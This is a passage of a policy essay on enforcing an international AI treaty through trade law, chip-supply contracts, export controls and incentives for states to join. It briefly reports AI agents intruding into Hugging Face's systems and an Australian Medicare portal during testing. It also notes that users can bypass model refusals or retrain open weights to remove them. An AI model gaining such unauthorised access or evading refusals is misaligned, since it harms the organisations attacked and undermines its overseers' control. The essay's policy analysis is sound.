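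The most useful precedent is a dispute over a 1989 United States law that banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that killed sea turtles. Exporting countries had to be certified, which in practice meant making their fleets use a device that lets turtles escape from nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles could justify the ban but found that the United States had applied it unfairly.

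The Appellate Body objected to several features of the American system:

- It required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States, even if another would have protected turtles as well.
- American officials had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the four that complained.
- Caribbean countries had three years to adapt, while others had only four months.
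- Applicants had no proper hearing, written reasons for a refusal, or right of appeal.
- Customs officers turned away shrimp caught with the approved device if the country they came from had no certificate.

The United States then changed its guidelines to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and offered to negotiate with the other countries. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised system against a challenge from Malaysia. The United States had to negotiate in good faith, but it did not have to reach an agreement before enforcing its ban.

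A model's behaviour does not show how much computation went into training it, just as shrimp caught with the approved device looks the same as any other shrimp. The rulings suggest that a coalition may set conditions on how foreign products are made, at least where the harm affects its own interests. They also expose a legal weakness in certifying only states. If a coalition refused a compliant developer because its government lacked a certificate, it would repeat the fault the Appellate Body found in the treatment of shrimp caught with that device. Certifying individual developers separately would be fairer and easier to defend.

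A rule covering all of a developer's models is harder to justify, because the coalition might have to refuse a safe product over a different model that its customers never use. The coalition could answer that one company controls both models, unlike a shrimp boat, which does not control the rest of its country's fleet. That answer would be convincing only if the coalition applied the same company-wide rule at home.

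WTO judges also consider whether a restriction is necessary. Trager and colleagues list four considerations: the importance of the interest, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. A coalition could satisfy these more easily with rules based on an agreed international standard than with rules one government wrote for its own industry.

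Exempting domestic companies is legally risky. In 2005 the United States partly lost a case over its ban on foreign internet gambling because it had not shown that the ban also applied to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. A coalition would invite the same criticism if it let its own developers keep old models above the training cap while barring comparable foreign models.

Governments may also invoke an exception for essential security interests. Trager and colleagues note its broad wording, which lets a state take action that it "considers necessary". Since 2019, however, WTO panels have insisted on checking some of the other conditions, including whether an emergency in international relations exists. In 2022 they rejected the United States' use of the exception to defend steel and aluminium tariffs. Evidence of an imminent AI danger would make a stronger case than the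 one for those tariffs, but an emergency is a poor basis for a permanent licensing system. The exception also covers measures that carry out UN Charter obligations on peace and security, so a Security Council resolution would strengthen the coalition's legal position.

A WTO ruling against the coalition might take years to have any effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the result by appealing, unless both sides have accepted another form of appeal. The affected state could retaliate with tariffs much sooner. Good procedures matter partly because they give other governments less reason to support that retaliation.

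### Models that anyone can download

A market-access condition is weakest against a developer that gives its model away. Once the developer publishes the model's parameters, people in a party state can download them for free and run them on a private computer. The developer may have no office, bank account or customers there, which would make a fine of 3 percent of turnover difficult to collect. A ban on sales would not reduce the developer's revenue if it sells nothing there.

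The coalition can still restrict commercial use. It can forbid cloud companies from running an unapproved model for customers and businesses from building products on it. It can also require websites that distribute models to ask for proof of compliance before accepting an upload. These rules would bind all three groups under ordinary national law. They would keep the model out of most banks, hospitals and software companies, but a criminal could get a copy from another website or from someone who already had one.

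How much a ban would affect a developer depends on why it publishes its model. Some companies use a free model to attract customers to a paid version on their own servers, and they would lose future sales. A company that publishes for prestige, or because its government wants foreign users to adopt its technology, might also care about being excluded. A group that only wants everyone to have the model would lose very little.

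Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so regulators have to review it beforehand to have much effect. The coalition can require that review of developers in party states. It can also make the review a condition for an outside developer to sell its other products in the coalition's market, but this gives it no leverage over a developer with no other products to sell.

### Developers with no foreign sales and harm before any sale

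Some closed developers have no business in party states either. A military laboratory sells nothing to the public, and a company in a country as large as China can earn a great deal without foreign customers. In the calculation above, s would be zero for both, so they would lose nothing by refusing. A condition on imports could still discourage investors who hoped the company would expand abroad, but it would not impede a government that paid for the work itself.

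Harm can also occur before a developer offers a system for sale. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers. Soares describes the incident as an example of the risks the AI Act was meant to address. But the intrusion happened during the developer's own testing, so checking the product when it reached the market would not have prevented it. It also would not have stopped the internal agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal a month earlier.

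A coalition can attach conditions to a developer's conduct as well as its products. To keep selling any model in party states, a company would have to secure its unreleased systems, report intrusions within a fixed time and let inspectors examine its tests. Developers in party states would have the same duties under national law. OpenAI sells widely in Europe and Australia, so it would have a strong commercial reason to comply. The rule would still work mainly by deterrence, since suspending sales after an attack could not undo the damage. If a developer had no customers in the coalition, the parties would need to control something it uses before it has a product, such as chips.

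## Making chips, computing services and expertise depend on the same rules

A military laboratory with no foreign customers can ignore a market-access condition, but it cannot train a frontier model without chips. Unless its own country makes enough of them, it has to buy them abroad or rent time on someone else's. Under a supply condition, companies and researchers in party states provide chips, computing services, models and expertise only to developers who accept the treaty's standards.

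### Where the supply chain is narrow

In 2025 TSMC had about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and probably only two or three plants could run the process used to make most AI chips. Other steps in chipmaking depend on similarly few companies.

| Step | Main suppliers outside China | China's own position |
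|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, with AMD and Google well behind | Huawei and Cambricon design AI chips, mostly for Chinese buyers |
| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC makes Huawei's chips with older lithography machines |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML alone | A prototype, but no commercial machine |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Huawei and CXMT are developing their own |
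| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with roughly 60 percent of world spending in 2025 | Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent lead at home |

A finished chip needs every step from design to memory, so whoever controls one scarce step can attach conditions to the whole product.

China comes closest to having a separate chip supply chain. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell it an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which limits how many advanced chips SMIC can make. A US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, about 1 percent of the frontier chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. In December, Reuters described a Chinese lithography prototype that produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet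 made a working chip. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely.

Chinese chip production is growing from a small base, and some developers already rely on it. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei chips. But in November 2026 the US government thought it worth restricting Chinese rental of foreign data centres, which suggests that Chinese developers want more computing power than they can get at home.

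The United States is the other difficult case, because it has said it will stay out of any such treaty. Supply conditions are realistic mainly when it helps to impose them, and they then work best on developers outside China. A coalition without the United States could still include the home states of ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, and American companies could not equip a frontier data centre without those suppliers. But that leverage is weaker in practice, because Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection and ASML makes a key part of its machines in California.

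### Refusing to supply or supplying on conditions

Under a policy of denial, companies in party states don't sell chips, computing services or expertise to an outside developer, however it behaves. Conditional supply lets them sell to the developer once it signs a contract accepting the treaty's limits and inspections.

MIRI's draft denies non-parties both chips and the machines that make them, and it is stricter about the machines. Parties can normally expect approval to sell each other chips, but selling chip-making equipment requires a unanimous vote of the Executive Council even when the buyer is a party, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. The draft doesn't stop a developer in a non-party from renting chips inside a party state, where the training limits apply and inspectors can watch. This comes closer to equal obligations than the draft's other supply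 rules, though the draft mentions banning such rentals too if necessary.

Two other proposals make supply depend on the buyer's government. Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would bar a country from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Cullen O'Keefe's Chips for Peace (2024) is named after Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. Its members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and coordinate chip export controls so that non-members could not undercut them. Both proposals are more generous than denial because a government can earn access. Like the certification of states, however, they would shut out a careful laboratory if its government did not meet the conditions.

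Only conditional supply creates equal obligations for outside developers. A laboratory that accepts the coalition's conditions by contract is subject to the same limits and inspections as a competitor in a party state, and because it has agreed to them, the third-state rule is no obstacle. If the coalition refuses to supply a laboratory, that laboratory has no obligations to the coalition, may train whatever its existing chips allow, and has a strong reason to pay for a rival source.

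A serious argument for denial is that nobody can take back a chip once it has been delivered. A developer could follow the rules for a year, collect 10,000 chips, then expel the inspectors and start a banned run the same day. Conditional supply also weakens a government's reason to join, because its companies can get chips even if it doesn't.

The first risk depends on the input. A cloud company can cut off rented computing time in minutes, but chips last for years, and a chip factory can keep supplying its owner for decades. A coalition could therefore offer cloud time to any developer who signs, and chips to those who have kept to the terms for a while. Chip-making machines should need special approval for every buyer, including those in party states, as in MIRI's draft. The coalition can still reserve votes on the thresholds for states that join.

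Trade law is clearer for chips than for AI services, because chips are goods and the World Trade Organization generally forbids restrictions on exporting goods. In 2014 China lost a case over its limits on rare-earth exports, and in December 2022 it filed a complaint against American chip controls. The United States replied that the WTO could not review national security decisions. A conditional contract open to every buyer on the same terms would be easier to defend than a ban aimed at one country.

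### How the Chemical Weapons Convention trades with non-parties

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both denial and conditional supply, depending on the chemical. It sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and their ordinary uses.

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains nerve agents and mustard gas, which have almost no civilian use. A party may transfer them only to another party, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. The convention has banned trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties since April 2000. In its first three years, parties could sell them to a non-party that supplied an end-use certificate, which gave governments outside the convention time to join.

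Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Parties may still sell these to non-parties, but the government of the receiving state must certify that the buyer will use them only for permitted purposes and will not pass them on. The certificate must state the quantities, the uses and the name and address of each end user. The parties later considered stricter rules for Schedule 3 but did not agree on a ban.

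An AI treaty could grade its inputs in the same way, and it should copy the rule that the buyer's government signs the end-use certificate as well as the buyer. But the certificate is only a promise. It gives the convention's inspectors no right to enter a factory in a non-party state, and a government that lies loses little beyond future supplies. Chip contracts therefore have to include inspection from the start.

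Trade restrictions are also easier to follow under the chemical weapons ban than they would be under an AI treaty. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention, so parties lose very little trade by obeying it. An AI coalition would begin with many more outsiders, so its chip companies would lose more sales.

### What American export rules already do

The United States has the most developed law on attaching conditions to supply. Its foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Because of this rule, TSMC, a Taiwanese company with factories in Taiwan, stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the Commerce Department listed two Chinese chip designers and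 their subsidiaries (13 entities) in 2023, and foundries anywhere then needed an American licence to send them chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this approach to more chip-making equipment and memory.

The American rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or certain other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip capacity. An H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the rate used for earlier calculations,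 that many chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. A Chinese company could therefore rent just under the limit and still break MIRI's training cap, and this rule would not require a licence for the chips.

Several features would be useful in a treaty:

- The licence requirement follows the chip after its sale. If a foreign data centre starts serving restricted customers later, its operator needs permission, and the seller must warn buyers of this in advance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
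- A data centre that can't or won't describe its checks on customers creates a presumption against the seller. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the seller is then presumed to know of a violation.
- Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between linked sites.
- Data centres that already serve restricted customers on a large scale have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027.

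The US government will decide data-centre licences case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Advanced chips already needed a licence for about 40 countries, and the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass the chips on. In those five countries, recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports each month.

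The rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters and does not limit training itself. A Chinese start-up renting chips to build a harmless medical model can therefore trigger it, while an American company training at 10²⁶ FLOP does not. The condition on chip designers has a similar bias. Holland & Knight point out that designers from Israel, an American ally, cannot qualify for one of the two approved categories because of their location. A coalition could keep most of these controls but base them on a company's conduct instead of its nationality.

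The legal basis is also uncertain. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, so WilmerHale questions whether the department has the power to impose every part of the rule. A treaty party should pass a clear statute first, because a developer's lawyers would challenge whichever part of the scheme had the weakest legal basis.

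An earlier American rule comes closer to conditional supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January and replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for selling Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list remote users in China, Russia and six other places. Total shipments to China may not exceed half the number of chips sold for use in the United States.

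The conditions in the Bureau's summary protect American supplies and keep the chips from particular users. None of them limits the size of a training run or lets foreign inspectors into the buyer's site. Still, the rule shows that a government can sell advanced chips to its main rival on detailed written terms, which is the basic transaction a treaty would need.

### Terms for a supply contract

A contract for conditional supply could have seven main terms:

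> 1. The Developer shall keep all training by itself and its affiliates within the thresholds in force for developers in Party states, whatever chips it uses.
> 2. The Developer shall open every site where it trains AI to the Agency, give it the same records as a developer in a Party state would, and meet the same standard of proof.
> 3. The Developer shall not resell, move or lend the supplied chips, or rent out time on them, unless the Agency agrees and the new user accepts these terms.
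> 4. The Supplier shall deliver in instalments and release each one only after the Agency has accounted for the one before.
> 5. If the Agency has good evidence of a serious breach, the Developer shall switch off the chips at once and may reply within ten days. If the Agency confirms the breach, the Supplier shall end deliveries, computing services, software updates and repairs, and the Developer shall return the chips or let the Agency disable them.
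> 6. The Supplier shall not suspend supply for reasons unconnected with these terms.
> 7. The Supplier, the Developer and the Agency may each take a dispute to binding arbitration in a state that all three accept.

Paragraph 1 covers chips from every source so that a developer can't move banned training to Huawei chips. The order to switch off comes before the hearing in paragraph 5 because a developer with 10,000 H100s could finish four banned training runs in the ten days allowed for a reply.

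The supplier makes money by overlooking breaches, so it is the least reliable enforcer of the contract even though it is the obvious one. The Agency therefore signs the contract too, so that it can bring a claim by itself. The supplier's government can impose the strongest sanction, by making the same terms part of an export licence and prosecuting a supplier that keeps delivering after a confirmed breach. Arbitration against the developer is more useful than a court judgment, because more than 170 states, including the United States and China, have agreed to enforce foreign arbitral awards under a 1958 convention. Their courts may refuse on grounds of public policy, though, and Chinese courts might well do so if an award required a national champion to surrender its chips.

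A deposit would avoid some of that difficulty. Ten thousand H100s cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, and a developer that had placed a fifth of that in a foreign bank could lose $62 million without any court in its own country having to act. The coalition could also lease the chips and repossess them if the developer broke the rules. Nuclear trade offers a precedent. Since 1978, American law has required many nuclear cooperation agreements to include a right to demand the return of supplied material and equipment if the buyer breaks its safeguards or explodes a nuclear device. The host state would still have to let the chips leave, so its government should countersign the lease.

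Developers have reason to insist on paragraph 6, because they get very little in return for accepting inspections if a supplier's government can stop deliveries over a tariff dispute. The treaty must bind governments to the same promise as suppliers, since a contract between companies won't stop a minister from revoking a licence.

### The order that shut down two Anthropic models

Supply controls on a finished model were tested on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive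 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

According to the administration, Amazon had warned of ways to bypass the models' safeguards and Anthropic had not responded seriously (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

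He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick can restore the controls if the company breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

Withholding supply therefore produced new commitments from a leading developer in 18 days, faster than any treaty could. But the commitments came from an American supplier subject to its own government. The foreign users who lost access had broken no rule and could do little to get it back. European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. A coalition that withheld chips like this would push outside developers towards rival suppliers.

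The procedure was also poor, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the order was probably based on a 2018 export-control law that lets officials tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had used such letters for chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never to cut off every foreigner. The November rule has since abolished a separate, unenforced control on the parameters of advanced models, so the next restriction on a model might well come by private letter too. Under a treaty that held every developer to the same test, the government would have had to answer Anthropic's complaint that other companies' models had the same capability.

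### Duties not to assist

Training an AI model takes both chips and people who know how to use them. MIRI's draft forbids parties from assisting, encouraging or sharing prohibited research, for example by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying tools for it. The rule is meant to cover cases such as a company in one country hiring a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states must stop its own part of the work, so none can claim that the real violation happened elsewhere.

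The duty creates equal obligations only if the same research is also illegal inside the coalition. A party that banned help to foreigners while its own laboratories continued would be protecting a lead. Even with a ban at home, teaching and publishing are hard to restrict in a country that strongly protects speech. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A narrower duty covering money, employment and hands-on help would survive more legal challenges, although some useful knowledge would still reach developers outside the coalition.

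People can also undo a restriction on equipment by taking their expertise abroad. Reuters reported that former ASML engineers were on the team that built China's prototype of a lithography machine that no Chinese company could buy. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and a treaty party can't forbid the foreigners among them to return home.

Offering experts good alternatives may do more than penalties to keep them from working on banned systems. In 1994 the United States, Russia and others opened the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills. But AI researchers earn far more than those scientists did, and a coalition would struggle to match the offers of a rich government determined to build a banned system.

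### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

AI systems can now supply some of that expertise. *Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments agree on the text of a particular treaty and developers build agents that obey their users except when an instruction would breach it. The proposal covers agents that states deploy and leaves private use for later work.

Such agents could partly automate the enforcement of a supply condition. A coalition could let outside developers rent a capable research agent that helps with medicine or engineering but refuses to help with an unapproved training run. The terms would be equal if developers in party states used agents with the same restriction. The proposal's main attraction is that governments might be able to monitor one another less intrusively, because each could check how an agent was built and then worry less about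 every order it received.

Treaties are often ambiguous, so an agent also needs a way to interpret them. The paper considers using either the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties or special rules and a tribunal written into each treaty. Under its proposal, the state that deploys an agent would be legally responsible for what the agent does, and the agent would not need legal personality.

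The main weakness of treaty-following agents is that users may be able to bypass their refusals. Anthropic said that perfect resistance to bypassing was probably impossible for any provider at present. A user might also divide a forbidden project into small tasks that each look innocent, and a developer that has the model's parameters can retrain the agent to stop refusing. These agents would therefore work best as a service run on computers in party states, where the supplier can watch for evasion and cut off access. They could reduce the help an outside developer gets, but they would not restrict a system that the developer trained for itself.

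### How long the leverage lasts

An outside developer may already own enough chips. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 H100s on the day the coalition stops selling, and a fifth of the remaining chips fail each year, which is probably a high rate. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it reported 220 interruptions from faulty processors or their memory in 54 days. That is equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips a year, and not every fault destroyed a chip.

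| Years after the last delivery | Chips still working | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2.3 days | 234 days |
| 3 | 5,120 | 4.6 days | 1.3 years |
| 5 | 3,277 | 7.1 days | 2 years |
| 10 | 1,074 | 22 days | 6 years |

Cutting off the supply of chips would gradually prevent a laboratory like this from doing the largest training runs, but it could still break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for more than a decade. Better training methods would make this worse. If efficiency tripled each year, the laboratory's stock of chips would become 2.4 times as useful annually, even as it shrank. The coalition's offer of new chips would still attract a developer that wanted to keep up with the frontier, but it would matter much less to one that only wanted to cross a fixed danger threshold.

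Smuggling weakens the denial of chips from the first day. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimate is highly uncertain, but even the lowest figure would equip a laboratory like the one in the table. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network that they said had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Conditional supply should reduce demand for smuggled chips among developers willing to accept inspection, but not among those who smuggle to avoid it.

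A rival supplier is the more lasting threat, as happened with nuclear fuel. The United States built two reactors at Tarapur in India and agreed in 1963 to supply their fuel. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Congress barred nuclear fuel exports to countries that would not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, and American deliveries ended. France took over as supplier in 1982, and China and Russia later sold fuel too. The United States lost its leverage over India's other facilities, but inspectors stayed at Tarapur because the new suppliers also required inspection there.

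If Huawei eventually sells large numbers of good chips abroad, the coalition's contracts will bind only buyers who prefer Nvidia's. The conditions would then reach other buyers only if Chinese suppliers used the same terms. The coalition can offer China more for agreeing to this now, while Chinese developers still want foreign computing power, than it will be able to once China can make enough chips for itself.

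## Making it worthwhile for states to join and stay

Conditions on chips and market access become more powerful with every state that joins, because each new party takes suppliers and customers away from developers outside the treaty. A treaty with few parties has little to offer or withhold, so its drafters have to attract the first states before they can put much pressure on the rest. They then have to give every member a reason to stay.

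### Why states free-ride

A government gains by joining if

S + A + B − C > G − P.

On the left, S is the extra security the state gains from its own membership, A is the access to chips and markets that only parties get, B is its share of any common benefits, and C is the cost of compliance. On the right, G is what the state could gain by letting its developers do what the treaty forbids, and P is the penalty for staying out.

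The security term, S, is smaller than it looks because it counts only the security a state would lose by not being a member. If 50 other states restrain their developers, a state that stays out is also safer, even though it contributes nothing. Economists call this free-riding.

No authority can force states to join a treaty. Economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) therefore looks for agreements in which each member does better by staying than by leaving. It finds that they tend to have few members or to achieve little more than the same countries would have separately.

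A small example shows why. Suppose each unit of pollution cut by any country is worth $1 million to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2 million dollars. A country acting alone cuts one unit. In a coalition of m countries, each cuts m units, because the members count the benefit to one another. In millions of dollars, each member then gains m² from the coalition's cuts and pays m²/2 for its own, for a net gain of m²/2. If one member leaves, the others reduce their cuts to m − 1 units each and it cuts one, for a net gain of (m − 1)² + ½.

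In a coalition of four, a member gets $8 million by staying and $9.5 million by leaving, so it leaves. In a coalition of three, the two figures are equal, and in a coalition of two, staying is better. The coalition therefore cannot grow beyond three, however many countries there are.

Trade measures can change this result. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, an article Barrett co-wrote, attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol and MARPOL to feedback in which each new member increases the pressure on the countries still outside. More than 99 percent of oil now travels in ships that meet MARPOL's specifications. *Earth stewardship* describes the change as one from a prisoner's dilemma, in which every country does better by defecting, to a coordination problem, in which each country wants to take part if most others do. But a coordination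 problem can also end with every country staying out.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested trade penalties in a 15-region model of the world economy. Club members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He ran the model with four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and eleven tariffs, from zero to 10 percent.

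In one example, the carbon price is $25, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| US choice | Climate benefit minus cost | Effect of tariffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join, no tariff | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Stay out, no tariff | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Join, 4% tariff | −1.2 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Stay out, 4% tariff | 7.0 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

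The United States is $8.2 billion better off staying out if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off joining if there is a 4 percent tariff.

No region joined at a zero tariff, whatever the carbon price. At $25 a ton, a 3 percent tariff achieved all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5 percent tariff achieved nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff. Most regions preferred to pay the tariff, which left the club small and the penalty weak. A stricter treaty can therefore achieve less than a milder one.

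Across the 40 versions with a tariff, regions joined 68 percent of the time on average. The European Union joined in 83 percent of them, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and India in 53 percent. Nordhaus also started the model with the Kyoto Protocol's original members and no penalties, and the coalition collapsed every time.

### Which assumptions fail for AI

Climate damage accumulates, so a club that covers two thirds of the world still does some good. A limit on AI meant to prevent a catastrophe may not offer the same partial benefit, because a single outside developer could defeat it. Suppose ten states could each host such a developer, and each state has an independent 90 percent chance of joining and complying. The chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

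This affects the incentive to join in two ways. A state with a frontier developer can't free-ride on the others, because its own project would destroy the safety they provide. But if one capable state refuses to join, S falls to almost nothing for the others. The problem is less severe for dangers such as cybercrime, where fewer dangerous models still mean less harm. Nordhaus's model contains no catastrophic threshold, and he expects that adding one could make coalitions unstable when several countries enter or leave together.

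Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder still. In experiments on climate change, groups contribute money to avoid a simulated catastrophe. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that players may need to know the danger point to within 10 to 30 percent before they cooperate to avoid it. Proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would start regulating training at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

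Nordhaus's penalty also benefits the countries that impose it, an advantage that an AI coalition would lack. In the American example, more than two thirds of the trade incentive comes from the tariffs that the United States would charge others after joining. A country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale and earns nothing in return. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, but a great power probably would.

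Finally, the penalty for staying out may be small compared with the expected gains from AI. Staying out of the 4 percent club costs the United States $15.6 billion a year in trade. Stargate, a single American AI data centre programme, had an announced budget of $500 billion, although actual spending has lagged far behind.

### When a leading state would give up a race

For a state with a leading developer, G can outweigh everything else in the inequality. Aarne and Petrie model this case in an appendix to their study of hardware guarantees. Two powers have agreed to limit AI, and each considers breaking the agreement secretly to get ahead. The model has four quantities:

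- U(C), the value of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
- U(W), the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, compared with cooperation.
- P(doom), the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both sides, an outcome worth 0.
- P(W | D), the probability that a state wins if it defects first. Losing the race is also worth 0.

A state keeps to the agreement if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

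Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom). They base P(doom) partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They assume a race would be riskier than that. With these values, a state gains by defecting only if it has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. Quick detection should keep that chance near 50 percent, because the other side can respond at once.

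The same inequality applies to a state deciding whether to join, except that one side may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie argue that even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might join, given plausible values, but the second row shows that their own example values don't support this.

| Chance of winning | U(W) | P(doom) | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.68 | Join |
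| 80% | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.08 | Stay out |
| 80% | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.96 | Join |
| 80% | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.94 | Join |
| 80% | 2 | 0.2 | 1.28 | Stay out |
| 80% | 2 | 0.4 | 0.96 | Join |

With U(W) at 1.5, the leader changes its mind when P(doom) passes one in six. If P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), here one third, racing doesn't pay even for a state that is certain to win. (The paper prints this cut-off as 1/U(W), which does not follow from its inequality.)

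The two states could also bargain. In the second row, the leader would join if the agreement were worth 8 percent more to it. The trailing state has a 20 percent chance of winning and expects only 0.27 from the race, so it has good reason to make concessions. Under equal obligations, it could offer money, trade or a larger share of the benefits, but not a looser limit for the leader's companies.

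Whether the leader joins depends on assumptions that no government can check. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the value of racing in the third row rises from 0.96 to about 1.01, and the leader stays out.

A third developer also changes the result. Suppose the two powers cooperate but an outsider still has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Cooperation is then worth 0.95. If the 20 percent risk of a race already includes outsiders, that is slightly less than the value of racing in the third row. A leader's willingness to join therefore depends partly on how well the treaty deals with outsiders.

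How a treaty is enforced also affects its stability. When inspectors only observe, a state that cheats gains little before the other side responds, but both sides hold large stocks of unrestricted chips and could resume the race almost immediately. Chips that block forbidden training would prevent the treaty from collapsing so suddenly. But a state that found a way around the block could do that training while its rival's chips remained locked.

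### Which states must ratify first

Governments don't want to restrain their own companies while a rival's companies face no such limits. Conditions for entry into force address this concern by delaying a treaty's obligations until enough states have ratified it. Earlier treaties defined "enough" in different ways.

| Treaty | States needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | In force in 1970, without France or China until 1992 |
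| MARPOL | 15, with half of the world's merchant tonnage | In force in 1983, ten years after the original text |
| Montreal Protocol | 11, with two thirds of world consumption in 1986 | In force in 1989, less than 16 months after signature |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 | In force in 1997, four days after the United States ratified |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55, including industrialised countries with 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions | In force in 2005, after Russia ratified |

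A treaty can be set to take effect once its members account for a minimum share of the regulated activity. This usually avoids the deadlock over the nuclear test ban treaty, which cannot take effect until every state on a list ratifies it. But a high minimum share can cause deadlock too. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the remaining countries could not reach the required 55 percent of industrialized countries' emissions without Russia, which used its position to win European support for joining the World Trade Organization.

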